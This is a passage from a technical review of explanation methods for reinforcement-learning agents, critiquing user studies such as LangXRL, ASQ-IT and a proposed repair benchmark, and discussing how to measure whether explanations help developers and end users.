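The program picks the object with the most influence on the decision and the object that the decision influenced most. It follows the strongest paths through the graph to work out what these objects did, then fills in the template "I observed X, so I did Y to achieve Z". In this example, the sentence would mention the pedestrian but not the van, because the template allows only one cause.

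The last part of the template presents a consequence of an action as its purpose. The graph may show that braking affected what happened to the pedestrian, but this doesn't establish that the policy braked for that reason. One interviewed practitioner had complained about a similar overstatement in another method's explanation, which said that a car accelerated because the next light was about to turn green and might not stay green for long. The practitioner suspected that the car accelerated because the road went downhill.

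An explanation can also seem more faithful than it is if it describes a strategy that players recognise but not how the network chose its action. An experienced StarCraft player in the user study was impressed that LangXRL mentioned "focus fire", in which several units attack one enemy, and concluded that the explanation reflected the agents' real decision-making. Wu and colleagues asked participants whether the explanations were consistent with the agents' behaviour, but did not measure fidelity directly.

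### Finding decisions that the researchers had changed

The user study included seven developers (four engineers, two graduate students and a professor) and seven end users of models that these developers had built. All 14 tried both LangXRL and a baseline from *Rationalization* (Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues, 2017). The baseline learns from people who think aloud while they do a task, and it explains an agent's action as if a person had taken it. Ehsan and colleagues designed it to be quick and satisfying for non-experts, and they acknowledge that its explanations need not reflect how the agent decides.

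To test abnormality detection, Wu and colleagues overrode the agents' decisions at ten moments in each task and asked the developers to report any abnormal behaviour. In the driving task, the results were as follows:

| Measure | LangXRL | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Planted abnormal decisions found | 87.1% | 66.2% |
| False reports | 18.2% | 30.7% |

With LangXRL, the developers found 61 of the 70 planted decisions (87.1%), which were split evenly among seven developers. The baseline's reported detection rate of 66.2% can't be a simple count out of 70, because 46 would be 65.7% and 47 would be 67.1%. The abstract reports that developers identified 20.9% more "abnormal behaviors and limitations", but 20.9 is the gap in percentage points between the two detection rates for driving. Wu and colleagues asked developers to rate whether each method helped to pinpoint limitations, but did not count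 the limitations they found. The median rating was 6 out of 7 for LangXRL and 5 for the baseline.

The rate of false reports is harder to interpret. With LangXRL, the developers reported 94 decisions, of which 61 were planted. Other practitioners judged 27 of the remaining 33 to be abnormal, which leaves six false reports. Wu and colleagues define the rate as the share of all reported decisions that were not abnormal. That definition gives 6 out of 94, or 6.4%, but they report 18.2%, which is 6 out of 33. They don't give the counts behind the baseline's 30.7%, so the two rates may not be comparable.

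The planted decisions probably also made the test easier for LangXRL. They override the policy's choices, so LangXRL may highlight the reasons for the action the policy would have taken while the screen shows a different one. One participant described using this mismatch. A StarCraft unit with low health normally hides, so if the system highlights low health and the unit attacks, something has gone wrong. But if a policy has learned to attack at low health, the highlighted reasons will match the action, and the developer won't have this clue. The baseline may even conceal an overridden decision, because it gives a human-sounding reason for whatever action it receives.

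The 27 abnormal decisions that nobody had planted are better evidence that LangXRL can help developers find real faults, because the policy made them itself. But the practitioners who judged them could have mistaken sophisticated decisions for bad ones. Without the matching count for the baseline, we also can't tell whether LangXRL helped developers find more such decisions than the baseline did.

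When the researchers corrected the decisions that developers had reported with LangXRL, the agents' driving success rate rose from 20.6% to 62.3%. Much of this gain probably came from undoing the researchers' own earlier changes. Correcting individual decisions also does not change the policy, so the agent would repeat its own mistakes on the next drive.

### Working beside the agents

The end users rated whether they knew where the agent would and would not work and how to collaborate with it. The median rating was 6 out of 7 for LangXRL and 5 for the baseline. This suggests they preferred LangXRL for this purpose, but participants in other studies have often felt they understood an agent when they did not.

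Wu and colleagues also tested performance by having each participant control one car or one StarCraft unit while agents controlled the others. Participants played ten episodes of each task. A driving episode counted as a success if the participant reached the destination without a collision, and a StarCraft episode counted as a success if the team won the battle.

| Task | Success with LangXRL | Success with baseline | Gap in percentage points | Relative gain | Gain in the abstract |
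|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 90.3% | 68.4% | 21.9 | 32.0% | 25.1% |
| StarCraft II | 65.2% | 51.5% | 13.7 | 26.6% | 16.9% |

The gains reported in the abstract match neither the percentage-point difference nor the relative gain. They may come from an earlier version of the data or from a calculation that Wu and colleagues don't describe.

The abstract also credits these gains to end users, although all 14 participants took the test and Wu and colleagues report only the combined results. If both groups had succeeded in 68.4% of the driving episodes with the baseline and the end users had not improved, the developers would have needed a success rate of 112% to raise the combined figure to 90.3%. So at least some end users probably did better in the driving task after using LangXRL, unless they had started well ahead of the developers. In StarCraft, the developers alone could account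 for the whole gain by improving from 51.5% to 78.9%.

Practice could explain part of the improvement in both tasks. Everyone used both methods, but Wu and colleagues don't state in which order. Researchers normally have half the participants start with each condition, as *StudyAlign* (2025) describes. If everyone used the baseline first, they would have had more experience of steering with a keyboard by the time they were tested on LangXRL, and they might have remembered some of the abnormal decisions. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025) found only small order effects among 713 people who corrected an image classifier's explanations. However, that study varied when the classifier made its mistakes, rather than which of two tools people used first, so it doesn't rule out a practice effect here.

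The comparison also favoured LangXRL because its participants saw replays, highlighted observations and editable information, while the baseline group saw only plain text. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, call this a "static-text baseline". Replays without any explanations might have produced much of the improvement. To find out, Wu and colleagues could have shown one group the baseline's sentences in LangXRL's interface and another group the interface without any sentences.

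A group without explanations would have been especially useful in the collaboration test, because explanations can distract people who have to act quickly. In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026), people who worked with an agent without explanations tended to do better than those who received explanations, although the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.136). LangXRL's participants studied the explanations beforehand, which may work better than reading them while driving.

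Wu and colleagues report neither individual scores nor significance tests, so one or two developers who did badly with the baseline could account for much of the gap. Seven people per group is a small sample, but it could still have produced convincing evidence. For example, if all seven developers had found more planted decisions with LangXRL, chance alone would produce such a one-sided result in only about one study in 64.

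### More detail, but no easier to understand

All 14 participants rated both methods on a seven-point scale for each of the four complaints. The table gives the median ratings, where higher is better.

| Statement | LangXRL | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| It gives enough detail about the agent's reasoning | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| Its explanations are consistent with the agent's behaviour | 5.5 | 4.0 |
| It gives reasonable explanations in most situations | 5.0 | 5.0 |
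| Its explanations are easy to understand | 4.5 | 5.0 |

LangXRL has its largest lead on detail and scores slightly lower on ease of understanding. Wu and colleagues attribute the lower score to the extra components that highlight important moments in the agent's history. The gap is too small to rely on much, since with 14 people a single changed answer can move a median by half a point. Still, the result shows that putting an explanation into ordinary language is not enough to make it easier to understand than a simpler one, even though Wu and colleagues chose to explain in sentences partly to avoid formalism.

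The combined ratings also don't show whether developers or end users found LangXRL easier. According to the interviews, formalism harms end-user support but not the other two goals, so a separate rating from end users would have been the best test of whether LangXRL had solved the problem.

Other studies suggest that the audiences do want different amounts of detail. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes an experiment with 100 people in which longer explanations made them slower and less satisfied. In other research it reviews, machine learning experts examined a system's intermediate outputs, while people outside machine learning prioritized a simpler model of the whole system. Wu and colleagues' interviewees complained about the "simplism" of this kind of model.

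Lay people can use detail if they have time for it. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) had 124 people with no AI training watch an agent play a simple strategy game. Each person saw saliency maps, reward decomposition bars, both or neither. Only the people who saw both described the agent's method significantly better than those who saw neither (p = 0.005). Eight people, all of whom had seen the reward bars, noticed that the agent's estimates wrongly included penalties for harming its own side when it was attacking the enemy. But the participants had a 20-minute tutorial and at least eight minutes for each decision, far more time than a passenger has.

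A tool can serve both end users and developers by showing a little at first and letting them ask for more. LangXRL has a quick mode that replays the episode and explains only the important decisions. Wu and colleagues propose a layered display that starts with the main influences and opens further branches as the user explores. An end user could stop at the first sentence, while a developer could continue to the individual observations. The first sentence still has to be right, because an end user who stops there won't see the evidence against it.

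### What people did with what they learned

Wu and colleagues don't say whether each comment came from a developer or an end user, but the content often makes it fairly clear. People who talked like developers turned what they saw into ideas for changing the agent. One noticed that the StarCraft agents rarely used information from more than three steps back, guessed that they used an LSTM, a kind of memory network, and suggested trying a GRU, another kind, instead. Another noticed that the car swerved more abruptly for pedestrians than for other vehicles, and suspected that its reward penalised hitting a pedestrian more heavily. A third wanted to change the network's structure from within the tool and watch how training went.

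Nobody in the study tested these hypotheses. The short memory, for instance, could come partly from LangXRL itself. Its graph links only neighbouring time steps, so it could miss something the network remembers directly from five steps earlier. Before replacing the network, a developer should check this by changing the older observation and running the agent again.

People who talked like end users used what they saw to decide how they themselves would behave. One found that the driving agent always ignored bikes coming from the right, and said he would be very careful when using it. Another learned that the car would not brake below 3 miles per hour unless the light turned red, and felt more confident about working with it. Neither needed to know why the agent behaved this way, though a developer would need to know this to repair it.

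End users can also gain trust for poor reasons. One participant who was new to StarCraft found it helpful to see the results of decisions, such as one unit drawing fire away from another, and said she tends to trust the agent if she knows the results. But knowing an action's result doesn't show that the action was a good choice, and she might trust a bad decision just as much if its explanation mentioned a result. Wu and colleagues planted abnormal decisions for the developers but removed them for the end users, so they tested only whether developers noticed bad decisions. They could have tested end users too by including bad decisions in their sessions and asking them when they would take over from the agent.

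## Engineers questioning and repairing faulty agents

The developers who tried LangXRL came away with ideas for changing their agents, but nobody tested the ideas. Debugging includes that test. An engineer notices odd behaviour, forms a hypothesis about the cause, looks for evidence, changes something and runs the agent again, usually several times over. Suppose a highway agent sometimes pulls out in front of faster cars:

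| Step | On the highway | What a counterfactual adds |
|---|---|---|
| Notice odd behaviour | The agent pulls out and a faster car has to brake | Little, because someone usually has to pick the moment first |
| Form a hypothesis | The agent may ignore the speed of cars behind it | A changed scene can suggest which feature matters |
| Look for evidence | Vary only the other car's speed and run the policy each time | A great deal, because the rest of the scene stays the same |
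| Change something | Raise the crash penalty, or train with more fast cars | Almost nothing about which change will work |
| Retest | Drive several hundred new runs | A check that the decision boundary moved, but not that the agent drives as well as before elsewhere |

Most experiments don't test whether people can repair a faulty agent. The lay people picked out the Space Invaders agent that couldn't see its ship, and the developers using LangXRL found 87% of the planted bad decisions, but neither group had to fix the faults.

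### Searching an agent's recordings for a planted fault

Amitai, Amir and Avni (2024), in *ASQ-IT*, present a system that helps engineers look for evidence. The engineer uses drop-down menus to describe how a clip should start, how it should end and what should happen in between. The program then searches recordings of the agent for matching clips. For example, a query might ask for clips in which the agent starts in lane 1 behind another car, is no longer behind one at some point, and finishes in lane 4. The program turns this into a formula of temporal logic, a notation for what holds at different times:

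$$(\mathit{lane}_1 \wedge \mathit{behind}) \wedge F\,\neg \mathit{behind} \wedge F G\,\mathit{lane}_4$$

Here $F$ means "eventually" and $G$ means "always from then on". The program reads a recording forwards to find where a matching clip ends, then backwards to find where it starts. A query takes under two seconds on average, including making the video.

ASQ-IT retrieves clips of the agent's real behaviour and doesn't generate counterfactuals, so its clips can't show an impossible scene or misstate what the agent did. But two clips usually differ in many ways at once, so an engineer can't change one car's position and keep everything else fixed. If a query returns no clips, the engineer also can't tell from that alone whether the agent avoids the situation or has never encountered it.

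Amitai and colleagues built a faulty agent by combining two highway agents. A normal policy drove until a trigger occurred, then a second policy took over. In the main test, the trigger was being in lane 2 "above" another car, meaning beside it in the lane nearer the top of the screen. The second policy then tried to hit other cars.

Thirteen graduate students who had taken at least one course in AI or machine learning stood in for developers. Eight used ASQ-IT. The other five watched video summaries from HIGHLIGHTS, the program that picked decisive moments for the Pacman study. These five had 40 clips, chosen for variety and ranked by importance, and could only move to the next or previous one. All thirteen students thought aloud while a researcher watched.

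The elimination task used a different combined agent, which began to favour the top lane after its trigger. Participants had to pick the trigger from four options. All eight people with ASQ-IT searched for the options one by one and found the right answer. The HIGHLIGHTS group mostly chose the option that appeared most often in the clips.

In the hypothesis task, participants watched two videos of the agent that tried to crash and suggested triggers. In the verification task, they used their tool to test these suggestions and chose a final answer.

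| | ASQ-IT (8 people) | HIGHLIGHTS (5 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested the exact trigger after two videos | 2 | 4 |
| Chose the exact trigger as the final answer | 4 | 1 |
| Average score before and after verification, out of 3 | 1.0, 1.9 | 2.0, 1.4 |

These numbers are too small to show the clear advantage that Amitai and colleagues see for ASQ-IT. Even if the tools were equally good, ASQ-IT would do at least this much better on the final answer in nearly a third of such studies. The change in average scores is also hard to interpret. In the hypothesis task, participants earned 2 points if the right trigger was among several they suggested. The final answer had to be a single trigger, so someone could lose a point just by choosing the wrong one of their suggestions.

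Three of the five participants who used HIGHLIGHTS rejected the correct trigger and chose a vaguer one. They complained that the clips often showed the moments around a crash but not the event that caused it. One of them watched 108 clips, which must have included many repeats, and still gave an only partly correct answer. A summary of important moments may help an engineer notice that something is wrong, but it gives them no way to test a particular suspicion. Amitai and colleagues suggest starting with HIGHLIGHTS and then moving to ASQ-IT, which fits the loop well.

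One ASQ-IT participant tried to work out whether the trigger was being above another car in any lane or only in lane 2. They searched for clips of the agent above a car without specifying a lane, but most of the results showed lane 2 again. With a simulator, an engineer could settle this by putting the agent above a car in lane 3 and watching what it does.

However, a search for a counterfactual state could easily have missed this fault. The aggressive policy apparently stays in control once the trigger has occurred. If so, changing the scene a few seconds later would not bring back normal driving, and the engineer would need to change an earlier moment, as ACTER does.

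The fault also suited ASQ-IT because the researchers built the trigger from terms in its menus. Participants in a separate usability study wanted to ask about speed and distance from other cars, which the menus did not cover. If the agent had gone wrong whenever another car approached too fast, no query could have described the trigger.

### Repairing Super Mario by editing the explanation

None of the ASQ-IT participants changed the agent, whereas *Interactive Explanations* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2021) let people go on to repair theirs. The agent plays a clone of the video game Super Mario Bros. After training on the original first level, it had to play a new level designed to make it fail in three places. In one, it ran into enemies when there were coins above it, and in another, it jumped in circles endlessly in front of a trapped enemy.

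A user pauses the game and asks "Why did?" about the agent's action or "Why didn't?" about another one. To answer a "Why didn't?" question, the system compares two seconds of simulated play after each action, then searches for a feature whose value would have to change for the agent to take the other action. The answer therefore includes both a counterfactual outcome and a counterfactual state.

For the agent that ran into enemies, the answer to "Why didn't it jump right?" was that it would have jumped if there had been a pipe in front of it. The explanation also described running right as safe, although there was an enemy ahead. A user could infer that the agent treats pipes, but not this enemy, as a reason to jump. After the repair, the agent jumped, and the new answer was that it would have run if there had been no enemy. In this case, the counterfactuals were useful for finding the fault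 and checking the repair.

To repair the agent, the user edits the explanation by selecting the features that matter, the action the agent should take and the goal it should pursue, such as killing an enemy. The program then builds a small practice area that matches these features and makes the chosen goal the only source of reward. The agent takes the suggested action for the first few steps, then follows its old policy with a 20% chance of acting randomly. This chance rises by five percentage points after each failure. Once the agent has reached the goal three times, the program uses the experience to compute a new policy for all the states with the selected features. This takes 5 to 30 seconds.

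The 13 users were not experts in reinforcement learning, though eight had a background in computer science. In the survey, 12 said their repaired agent could finish the level, but only eight said they had been able to make all the changes they wanted. Users took about 25 minutes on average to fix the three faults.

The study had no group without explanations, so it can't show how much the explanations contributed. Users could have watched the agent die, told it to jump and let it learn the rest in the practice area without asking any questions. Most users said the fields for the action and goal were the most useful. However, nine of the 13 preferred to ask only "Why didn't?" questions, and in those answers they most often valued the feature that would have changed the agent's decision.

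Users also repaired the behaviour without finding out what had caused it. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi later looked for the cause by training eight new agents with changed rewards, which took between three and seven hours. Six of these agents no longer had two of the faults, but all eight still ran into enemies beneath coins. The researchers concluded that this fault probably came from the agent's inaccurate model of the game, and the other two from its reward. An engineer would want to know this, because an inaccurate model could cause problems in places that nobody has patched.

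The repair would be harder to make in a deep RL agent. The Mario agent works with a short list of hand-designed features, so a program can replace its policy in the states that match a description. In a neural network, the same weights affect many situations, so training on a few situations can change the agent's behaviour in others. Even for the Mario agent, Arzate Cruz and Igarashi warn that contradictory patches for similar states can create new faults. They don't report whether the repaired agents could still finish the original level.

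### Overriding the policy with rules

Another way to repair an agent is to leave its network alone and override some of its decisions. Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues (2025), in *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement*, do this with a method called LEGIBLE. It starts by extracting rules from 600 recorded runs. One rule for a Pacman agent says which action the agent avoids:

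$$\text{not north} \leftarrow \text{no food to the north} \wedge \text{wall to the north}$$

A person who knows the game then supplies relations between situations. For example, if the maze is rotated by 90 degrees, the correct action should rotate with it. The program uses these relations to produce versions of the rule for east, south and west. For the highway, the relations extend a rule about one car to other cars, and a rule about moving left to cover moving right.

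Next, the program makes the agent obey each set of related rules for 100 runs on the road or 250 in Pacman. If the agent's reward rises significantly, its policy must have failed to do in some situations what it already did in others. The Pacman agent, for instance, had learned to avoid some walls only under additional conditions. The test is a form of counterfactual outcome, measured over whole runs rather than at one moment.

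Finally, the program combines the useful rules and leaves them switched on. The table shows the average reward for DQN driving agents, with five training runs for each task:

| Task | Original agent | Trained twice as long | Original agent with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 41.7 | 68.9 | 110.4 |
| Highway, fast version | 48.1 | 74.3 | 193.8 |
| Merging | 23.8 | 25.6 | 28.7 |
| Junction | 11.5 | 11.7 | 12.7 |
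| Roundabout | 361.0 | 499.0 | 777.2 |

In six Pacman levels, the rules raised the reward by 20% to 52%, while longer training made little difference. Tappler and colleagues report the largest improvement in driving as 273% in one place and 274% in another, but their averages for the fast highway imply 303%. They may have averaged the percentages from the five training runs.

Few other explanation methods can offer repairs with measured effects like these, but it is less certain that the repairs came from understanding the policy. Tappler and colleagues also tried random rules of similar lengths, and in three of the five driving tasks these exposed more weaknesses than the rules based on symmetry. On the standard highway, 14% of the random rule sets improved the agent significantly, compared with 5% of the symmetry-based sets. With a significance threshold of 0.05, a few per cent of useless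 rule sets would pass by chance, so the 5% could be mostly noise. The large gain from the combined rules suggests that at least some were useful.

When a random rule improves the agent, the engineer still learns little about what was wrong with it. A rule derived from the agent's own behaviour at least shows what the agent does correctly and where it fails to do the same. No engineers took part in the study, so nobody knows whether they would find these rules helpful or simply leave them switched on.

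The rules don't fix the fault in the network, and they can be wrong in other settings. For example, treating left and right alike might earn more reward in the simulator, but it is a bad idea in a country where drivers may overtake only on one side.

### Faults in the training code

Explanations of a policy start from what training produced, but many mistakes occur earlier, in the training program. *Toward Debugging Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs with RLExplorer* (Bouchoucha, Haj Yahmed and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that monitors training as it runs and warns the engineer about suspicious patterns, such as an agent that repeats one action more than ten times or stops trying random actions too early. Each warning comes with likely causes and advice, but RLExplorer does not explain the agent's decisions.

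Bouchoucha and colleagues first tried it on programs that people had posted on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers ask for help. It correctly diagnosed 10 of 12 faults. They then planted five faults in a program that trains a DQN agent to balance a pole on a moving cart:

- unsuitable starting values for the network's weights
- unsuitable starting values for its biases, the constants added at each unit
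- choosing actions with the target network, a second copy that should only provide a steady target for training
- never updating that copy
- reducing the share of random actions too quickly

Fifteen developers of deep RL systems, with up to five years' experience, spent 15 minutes looking for faults by hand. They diagnosed 0.87 faults on average, and six found none. They then used RLExplorer for 10 minutes and diagnosed an average of 3.13 faults.

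The comparison is somewhat unfair to both methods. Participants worked by hand first, so they already knew the program when they got the tool, but the faults they had already found no longer counted. The researchers had also marked where the faults were, so participants only had to work out what was wrong there. Bouchoucha and colleagues counted diagnoses and did not require anyone to repair the program or train a better agent with it.

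A counterfactual explanation probably could not have found most of these faults. A badly placed decision boundary could result from poor starting weights, an outdated target network or too little exploration, just as the A2C driving agent's late lane changes could have several causes. If a mistake only slows training and the agent eventually learns to balance the pole, its decisions may show no trace of the mistake.

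A badly chosen reward causes the opposite problem. An agent that is rewarded for speed but not penalized for cutting in can learn smoothly and reliably to cut in. RLExplorer's checks on the learning process would probably not detect a problem, but a few counterfactual outcomes on a busy road would make it obvious. An engineer who doesn't yet know where a fault is therefore needs to examine both the training and the finished policy.

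### Scoring an explanation by the repaired agent

A fair comparison would give engineers the same faulty agents but different explanations, then measure how well the agents worked after the engineers repaired them. In August 2026, Rachum and colleagues proposed a benchmark called EvalXRL that does roughly this, with a language model in place of the engineer. They report no results but promise a pilot run in a follow-up paper, which does not appear to have come out by early October.

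They would plant malfunctions by changing an agent's training code or its environment. A coding agent, which is a language model that can run programs and edit files, would then receive one explanation method and try to repair the agent. It could read the source code, run experiments, ask for as many explanations as its budget allows and retrain the agent. A separate program that it can't alter would calculate the score:

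$$\text{score} = \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\!\left(\frac{P_{\text{post}} - P_{\text{broken}}}{P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{broken}}}\right)$$

Here $P$ is the agent's performance, measured after the repair, before the repair, and without any malfunction, and clipping keeps the score between 0 and 1. If the agent earns 76 after the repair, 20 before it, and 100 without any malfunction, the score is (76 − 20)/(100 − 20), or 0.7.

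The same coding agent would also attempt each repair without any explanation method. If it scores 0.5 that way, only 0.2 of its score with an explanation can be credited to the explanation. A second control would give the agent a description of the malfunction, to show how hard the repair is once the cause is known. The Mario and LangXRL studies did not include the control without explanations, which would have answered the main doubt about both.

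One planned task is a six-by-six grid with large treasures worth 10 points and small ones worth 1. One malfunction sets the discount factor to 0.3 instead of 0.99. If a large treasure is six steps away, the faulty agent values it at $10 \times 0.3^5 \approx 0.02$ and prefers a small one next to it, while a sound agent values the large treasure at about 9.5. Another malfunction caps rewards during training so that large and small treasures count the same, and this agent also chooses small treasures nearby.

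Counterfactual states could separate the two causes. In one such state, the large treasure is two steps away, the small one is one step away, and the agent can take only one of them. The short-sighted agent now values the large treasure at $10 \times 0.3 = 3$ and takes it, but the agent that can't tell the treasures apart still takes the nearer one.

But the coding agent might not need this evidence, because it can read the training code, where a discount factor of 0.3 is easy to spot. If it repairs most agents without help, the benchmark will have little room to show that any explanation is useful. Other planned malfunctions are harder to spot. In one, a traffic light controller has trained only on quiet periods and then has to handle rush hour, so the code contains no mistake.

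Rachum and colleagues expect different methods to suit different malfunctions, so no single ranking of methods would make sense. They also expect the coding agent to do well but not perfectly when it has the correct diagnosis, because repairing a fault can be harder than diagnosing it. Finally, they predict that at least one method will make the repair of at least one malfunction worse by drawing attention to something true that isn't the cause. A counterfactual could easily do this. An engineer who learns that an agent would have braked for a nearer car may spend a day investigating how the agent handles distance when the fault is in a speed sensor.

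### Would the results apply to human engineers?

Coding agents already do some of the work of engineers, and the benchmark would directly measure whether an explanation helps them. Rachum and colleagues argue that an explanation that fails to help a language model probably won't help a human either, but one that helps the model may still be useless to a human.

The first half of this argument seems doubtful for pictures and videos. In the Space Invaders study, lay people noticed that a ship stayed still from one screen to the next. The benchmark's standard coding agent works through a command line, where text and numbers are much easier to use than images, so it might learn nothing from pictures that an engineer would understand at a glance. Each method would also come in a package with instructions and examples, so a poor score could reflect flaws in the package rather than the method.

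A coding agent can run a thousand tests in the time an engineer takes to watch a few clips, so an explanation that saves ten tests may help the engineer a lot but the coding agent only a little. The coding agent's model may also recognize standard faults from its training data. Rachum and colleagues plan to check for this by asking it to identify a malfunction from a description before showing it the code.

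They also plan to interview about 12 people with software experience and compare their judgements of the explanations with the coding agent's results. The interviewees would answer questions such as what the agent will do next, but would not repair anything, because a failed repair could reflect poor programming rather than a poor explanation. This is a sensible test of whether people understand an explanation, but it would not show whether a human engineer repairs an agent better with a counterfactual than without one.

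## How to measure whether an explanation served its audience

An explanation might help somebody repair an agent, among other uses. Gyevnar and Towers argue that researchers should judge explanations of RL agents by such uses, with objective tests that suit each explanation's audience and purpose.

They want to measure "actionability", which they define as an explanation's ability to affect what people do. By that definition alone, a convincing falsehood would score well, because it also changes behaviour. Most of their tests avoid this problem by comparing people's answers with what the agent actually does, or by measuring how well the work gets done.

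The tests serve two purposes. "Debugging" covers checks before release and investigations after a failure, and "teaming" covers people working with an agent in use. Gyevnar and Towers illustrate both with a small grid world in which a trained agent plays a soldier protecting a farmer from skeletons, but they ran no experiment of their own.

### Tests for debugging

| What people do | Example | Main weakness |
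|---|---|---|
| Predict the next action | Say whether the soldier will move north, south, east or west, or attack | Can be easy to guess, and covers one step out of thousands |
| Identify the goal | Choose between protecting the farmer, only killing skeletons and dying quickly | Needs a separately trained agent for each goal |
| Identify the sub-goal | Say whether the soldier is heading for the nearest bridge or the skeletons' cave | Nobody agrees on what counts as a sub-goal |
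| Find a change that would alter the action | Work out that the soldier would attack if the farmer were three tiles nearer | A counterfactual explanation may contain the answer |
| Answer any of these against a timer | Record how long each prediction of the soldier's move takes | Very noisy |

People can score well on a prediction test by guessing. If a highway agent chooses "Faster" in 70% of scenes, someone who always answers "Faster" gets 70% right without understanding anything. Gyevnar and Towers therefore recommend that every study include a group without explanations. That group could also get a plain description of the agent's next action, which would show whether an explanation adds anything to knowing what the agent will do.

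A test can't measure understanding if the explanation contains the answer. Suppose a passenger reads that the agent would have moved left if the other car had been 35 metres back, and the test then asks how far back that car had to be. The passenger can answer correctly just by repeating the number. For the same reason, if a test asks people to predict the agent's next action, the explanation can't name that action, although naming it might be useful in practice.

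Researchers can avoid this problem by asking about a new scene, as Gajcin and Dusparic did when they tested RACCER. A passenger who has seen counterfactuals for an agent driving at 110 km/h could estimate how far back the other car must be at 90 km/h. The researchers would run the policy to find the true distance, then score the passenger by the error in metres. Because only one number varies, this also addresses another concern of Gyevnar and Towers, that finding the smallest change takes a lot of computing.

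Gyevnar and Towers intend these tests for developers, but predicting the agent's next action seems more important for end users. A developer can run the agent to see what it will do, while a safety driver has to predict its action unaided and in time to take the wheel.

Answering time is easy to record but hard to interpret, because a short time can mean that someone understood quickly or gave up quickly. *Why?* (2021) set out to compare how long people took with two explanation tools, but several people gave up on the wordier one, which ruled out a fair comparison. In the Pacman study by Towers and colleagues, right and wrong answers took similar times for three of the four kinds of explanation. For the fourth, a sentence describing the next action, right answers took longer (p = 0.029), but with four comparisons, chance alone would produce at least one result this strong about one time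 in nine.

### Tests for teaming

The most direct test of teamwork is whether the team completes its task. Gyevnar and Towers cite Puri and colleagues, who measured how well people solved chess puzzles with explanations from a supporting agent. But people can solve many puzzles without help, so a good score doesn't show that the explanation contributed.

Researchers can also count conflicts, such as teammates blocking each other or trying to do the same job. If the farmer and the soldier can't explain their plans to each other, they may stay side by side, which keeps the farmer safe but leaves the fields untended. Conflicts are hard to measure because somebody has to decide what counts as one. In a car, researchers could count how often the safety driver and the agent try to steer in different directions, but some of those disagreements prevent crashes.

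The time a team takes to finish is a third measure. If the soldier's explanations are useful, for example, the farmer should bring in the harvest sooner. But a farmer who stops reading them may also finish sooner, so a faster team doesn't necessarily have better explanations.

### Why ratings cannot replace these tests

People often prefer an explanation that helps them less. In *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies*, Tambwekar and Gombolay (2023) had 231 people predict what a simulated highway car would do next, first without an explanation and then with one. The explanation described the car's whole policy as a decision tree, a program or one of two versions of a text. After adjustment for their backgrounds, people given the tree answered about 1.1 to 1.3 more of the four questions correctly than people given either text. But people rated the more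 readable text more useful than the tree.

The best format also depended on the audience. The less computing experience people had, the better the readable text did compared with the tree and the program. A company that tested its customers and engineers together could therefore pick a format that suits only one group.

Ratings can also reflect the agent more than the explanation. Before the test, some of Tambwekar and Gombolay's participants watched a video of the car reaching the finish line, while others watched it crash. The same policy drove in both videos. Participants who saw the crash had a worse attitude toward the explained agent, but they predicted its actions just as well.

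For an end user, the most serious mistake is probably to follow an agent that is wrong. *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (Silva, Schrum and colleagues, 2025) measured how many wrong suggestions people accepted from an assistant. Participants directed a simulated self-driving car through a city while the assistant suggested turns, about 30% of them wrong, and explained them with a sentence, a highlighted picture or a decision tree.

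In the main experiment, which had sixty participants, one version of the assistant chose the kind of explanation each person said they liked. Another also took into account which kind had led that person to make fewer mistakes, and gave this more weight when a mistake seemed likely. People accepted more wrong advice from the version that followed only their preferences (p = 0.02), although they gave that version more positive feedback while using it.

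The test was easier than real supervision. The researchers wrote the explanations by hand and gave the wrong ones a telltale feature, such as a mention of the weather, which they had trained participants to spot. Each person also compared only two versions of the assistant, so each result comes from only some of the 60 participants. Even so, accepted errors are a better measure for a safety driver than satisfaction, because they count the failures the driver is there to prevent.

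### Prediction tests can mislead too

People can ignore an AI system's explanation when they are making their own decision, but they must study it when their task is to predict the system's answer. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) compared these situations using pictures of food. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients on a plate, and was right 75% of the time. It explained its answers by either showing similar plates or listing the ingredients it had recognised.

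In one experiment, 183 people predicted an AI's answers about plates of food, using explanations that either showed similar plates or listed ingredients. They were right 64% of the time with both kinds of explanation, and most preferred the similar plates. In another experiment, 102 people judged the food themselves, most of them with the AI's advice. Those who saw explanations mostly preferred the ingredient lists. But when the AI was wrong, they gave the right answer 63% of the time with the similar plates and only 48% with the lists. The prediction test had not shown this difference, and most people in the second experiment preferred the explanation that helped them less when the AI was wrong.

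The experiment also shows why a study needs more than one control. People with explanations were right 74% of the time, compared with 68% for people who got only the advice and 46% for people who got neither. Someone who accepted all the advice without thinking would have scored 75%, so these results don't establish that the explanations succeeded.

Buçinca and colleagues then asked 11 people to think aloud while judging the food. This group's preferences resembled those of the people who had predicted the AI's answers. Talking about an explanation probably makes people pay more attention to it. The students who used ASQ-IT to search for a planted fault also thought aloud, so they may have worked more carefully than engineers normally do.

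### What ratings are still good for

Gyevnar and Towers would keep ratings alongside the objective tests. Ratings help show whether people will use an explanation. This matters because an accurate display doesn't help a passenger who switches it off. One of Tambwekar and Gombolay's participants called the program "functionally useless", and designers can use comments like this to decide what to fix.

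Ratings of confidence are especially useful when researchers compare them with accuracy. Tambwekar and Gombolay do this with the score

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{4} c_i^{\text{after}}\,\delta_i^{\text{after}} - \sum_{i=1}^{4} c_i^{\text{before}}\,\delta_i^{\text{before}}$$

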